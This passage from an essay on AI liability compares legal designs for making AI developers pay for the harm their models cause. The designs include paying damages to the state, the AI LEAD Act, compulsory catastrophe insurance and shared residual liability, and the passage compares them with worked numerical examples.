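Old rules against trading in injury claims obstruct both plans. O'Connell called for their repeal at least a decade before many other academics took up the idea, according to *Jeffrey O'Connell and the Market in Tort Claims* (2013). If the rules stayed, he proposed letting insurers acquire only the right to waive their policyholders' claims. That would be bad for safety because a developer protected by a waiver would owe no damages. The plan long predates modern AI, and nobody seems to have adapted it to AI.

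### Paying damages to the state

In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2019) considers two self-driving cars that collide, costing each owner $25,000, for a total social cost of $50,000. If each manufacturer must compensate the other car's owner, it passes that expected cost on to its own customer through a charge per mile. Each owner therefore recovers their own $25,000 loss but pays for the other's. Each owner's net cost is $25,000, the same as if nobody were liable, so customers demand too little safety and travel too much.

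Shavell's solution is for the manufacturers to pay the state. Each owner then bears their own $25,000 loss as well as the charge for the other's, and so takes account of the full $50,000. In the model, *h* is the harm to each owner, *y* is mileage, *k* sets how often cars meet, and *q*₁ is the change in the probability of an accident when one car's maker spends another dollar on safety. Society should keep spending until

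1 = −*ky*²*q*₁ × 2*h*

which means that the last dollar prevents exactly a dollar of harm. With ordinary strict liability, or none, customers stop at

1 = −*ky*²*q*₁ × *h*

and paying the state restores the missing *h*.

Victims would receive whatever their own insurance policies provide. This separates compensation from deterrence, which comes from charging the manufacturer according to the harm. An insurer could pay within a month even if the government took three years to collect. Rosenberg and Adediran, who would apply the rule to medical devices, add that courts could estimate damages from a sample of cases, since deterrence requires an accurate total but not an accurate share for each victim.

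Shavell's halving result doesn't apply well to AI because it depends on both sides causing and suffering harm, as in a car collision. Where one side causes the harm and the other suffers it, Shavell thinks ordinary strict liability may work tolerably well if careless victims recover less. The formula provides a better argument in the case of AI. The state could claim for all harm, insured or not, and would have to prove only causation, so the formula's first term and the chance of success would both rise.

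But the share pursued might fall, because victims would gain nothing by reporting a loss. Suppose the surveying firm's developer faced a $400,000 payment to the state. It could offer the firm $60,000, more than the firm's $50,000 deductible, to blame an employee for the missing files. Shavell expects self-driving cars to avoid this problem because they would record crashes electronically. He is unsure about using the rule elsewhere because other accidents are easier to hide. Rosenberg and Adediran would require health insurers to report device injuries to the Food and Drug Administration. Insurers could report AI losses too, but they would have to recognise that AI was involved, and the United States has no close counterpart to that agency for AI.

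Uninsured victims would get nothing under this rule. Shavell answers that first-party insurance is widespread and costs less to run than lawsuits. This answer works well for injuries and damaged cars but poorly for defamation by a chatbot or rejection by a hiring tool, which ordinary insurance rarely covers. Nobody seems to have proposed this rule for AI other than self-driving cars.

### Smaller changes to the existing system

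A legislature could instead leave the claims with insurers and make them easier to win. Under the British recovery right for self-driving cars, an insurer must still prove a defect or negligence. A stronger version for AI would let an insurer recover from the developer by proving only that the model caused the loss. The objection is that a developer would then pay for some losses it could not reasonably have prevented, and would charge customers more.

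The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Durbin and Hawley, would pass more of the cost to developers, but not all of it. It counts financial injury as harm, which would remove the economic loss problem for claims under the bill. If the developer is in the case and able to pay, the court would have to dismiss a deployer that had neither substantially modified the system nor deliberately misused it. Claims would then go straight to the developer. Under the formula's assumed values, this would raise what the developer pays per dollar of harm from less than one cent to 7.2 cents.

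The bill has two gaps, however. Its definition of a developer is broad enough to include product builders, so some claims might reach only them and not the model's developer. It also lets attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue, but does not list insurers or businesses. A health insurer could argue that it stands in a patient's place, but the surveying firm's insurer might have no claim to take over, because the firm is a business. The European directive names subrogated claimants, which removes the doubt about the health insurer, and one sentence in the bill could do the same.

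Limits on liability waivers and caps would let insurers recover a larger share of their losses, which would make more claims worth pursuing. The AI LEAD Act would void contract terms that waive rights or "unreasonably" limit liability, so courts would have to decide whether a cap of 12 months' fees is unreasonable. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a similar ban in another bill. For catastrophes, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), another model bill for the states, would override caps and arbitration clauses and void customers' promises to indemnify developers.

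The case for protecting start-ups is strong, because they can do little to test or fix the model (Future of Life Institute, 2026). But a bank with its own lawyers and insurers might reasonably prefer a cheaper model with a cap on the developer's liability, and a ban on such caps would take away that choice. Developers also have political influence. OpenAI has backed a state bill that would limit their liability for catastrophic harm (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*).

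Duties to keep and share AI logs would make insurers' recovery claims more likely to succeed. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill and the EU's AI Act already address keeping logs, but an insurer also needs to see them before it decides whether to sue. These duties would put privacy at risk, because the logs can contain a company's confidential files. A narrower rule could require developers to preserve records only once somebody reports a loss, but it would miss losses that nobody notices until the logs are gone.

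Small claims also need a cheap procedure. Motor insurers arbitrate for $50, and a shared arbitration panel for AI claims could lead insurers to try to recover a larger share of their payments. Developers would nearly always be defendants, so a law would probably have to make them join. The panel could use the sampling idea from Rosenberg and Adediran. If 1,000 businesses each lost $5,000 to what looked like the same fault, the panel could hear 50 cases chosen at random. If the insurers won 20 of them, the developer would pay 40% of the $5 million total, or $2 million. The panel would sometimes charge a developer for someone else's mistake, and private hearings could hide a dangerous fault unless the panel published its findings.

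### Direct liability with compulsory insurance

The main alternative, Trout's 2024 plan, makes little use of recovery claims. It covers events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The developer would be strictly liable up to a cap and would have to carry insurance, and no other company would be liable. For these events, strict liability would make claims more likely to succeed, sole liability would mean claims no longer had to pass through other companies in the supply chain, and the required insurance would guarantee that money was available.

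Trout argues that premiums would be unaffordable without the cap, and that a cap far above about $200 billion would probably make developers do less without making them more careful. In practice, a developer's liability is already limited to what it can pay, so an insured cap above that amount is an improvement.

One argument for making insurance compulsory is that the developers that move fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger, a form of the "winner's curse". A premium would make them pay now for a remote cost they might otherwise ignore. Trout also expects insurers to pool their capacity and inspect developers, as nuclear insurers inspect power plants. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar argument from car insurance. Car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, and they want accurate ratings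 because they pay for the crashes.

Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about insurers as regulators apply fully here. A more immediate problem is whether insurers would supply the cover, since $200 billion is about six times what the September 11 attacks cost them. If no insurer sells it, requiring developers to buy it amounts to a ban. CSIS gives the example of oil tankers, which need liability insurance to dock at nearly all major oil ports. When tankers carrying Iranian oil lost access to that insurance, Iran's exports plummeted. Trout proposes government backing for risks that are strictly uninsurable, while AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if the disaster happens.

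The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill would also make developers strictly liable, but it would not cap their liability or require insurance. It would apply to harm such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months. The bill would exempt deployers from its own liability rule, but not from liability under other laws.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one frontier firm causes more damage than it can pay for, the others cover the rest, in shares that reflect how risky each one is. This would give firms a reason to watch each other and share safety tools. The firm at fault would normally have to spend everything it had first, so that firms don't rely on their rivals to pay. An exception might apply if its collapse would hand its technology to someone more reckless.

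Friedman accepts that the scheme does nothing if courts rarely hold developers liable. Another weakness is that the suggested measure of risk uses computing power, model size and revenue, so a careful firm would pay as much as a careless one of the same size, as with the flat vaccine tax. Firms that cooperate on safety could also start to coordinate prices. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably comply with antitrust law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt.

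### Comparing the designs

Suppose a developer's models cause 20,000 losses a year of $5,000 each, or $100 million in total. They also have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $500 billion catastrophe. The developer could pay at most $100 billion, and its competitors together could pay at most another $300 billion.

Assume that, under present law, insurers pay for 60% of either harm, win half their cases and collect 80% of what they claim. They pursue only 10% of the small losses but all of the large one. The pass-through rate for the small losses is then 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 2.4%. After a catastrophe, insurers that won would be entitled to $240 billion but could collect only $100 billion. With an even chance of winning, they would recover $50 billion on average, or 10% of the damage.

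The other designs change these assumptions as follows:

- Under unlimited subrogation or O'Connell's plan, insurers claim for 90% of the harm and pursue 15% of small losses.
- With all the smaller changes together, insurers pursue half of the small losses, win 70% of cases and collect 90%.
- When damages go to the state, it claims for all harm, wins 80% of cases and collects in full, but finds only 30% of small losses.
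- Compulsory insurance applies only to catastrophes, with an 80% chance of success and a $200 billion cap.
- Shared liability leaves the odds as they are, but competitors cover what the developer cannot pay.

| Design | Small losses: developer pays | Catastrophe: developer pays | Catastrophe: others pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | 2.4% | 10% | 0% |
| Unlimited subrogation or O'Connell's plan | 5.4% | 10% | 0% |
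| Smaller changes together | 18.9% | 14% | 0% |
| Damages paid to the state | 24% | 16% | 0% |
| Compulsory insurance | 2.4% | Premiums | 32%, its insurers |
| Shared residual liability | 2.4% | 10% | 14%, its competitors |

Suppose a $5 million confirmation step would halve the small losses. If the developer's payments fell in proportion, it would save $1.2 million under present law and $2.7 million under unlimited subrogation, so it would not build the step. It would save about $9.5 million with the smaller changes and $12 million if damages went to the state, so it would build the step in either case. Much of that difference comes from assuming that more claims would be pursued, which is the assumption with the least evidence behind it.

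Suppose that spending $50 million a year would halve the risk of the catastrophe. The developer would save an expected $25 million a year under present law and $40 million if it paid damages to the state, both less than the precaution would cost. With compulsory insurance, halving the risk would cut the fair premium from $160 million to $80 million. The developer would then spend the $50 million, but only if its insurer could tell that the risk had fallen. Under shared liability, the developer would save $25 million and its competitors $35 million. Their combined savings would exceed the cost of the precaution, so the competitors would have reason to help pay for it or to press the developer to act.

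Strict liability for catastrophes would also work better combined with shared liability. If all victims could claim and had an 80% chance of success, the industry would pay 64% of the damage on average. But three-quarters of that money would come from competitors, and some might go bankrupt over a model they had no part in building.
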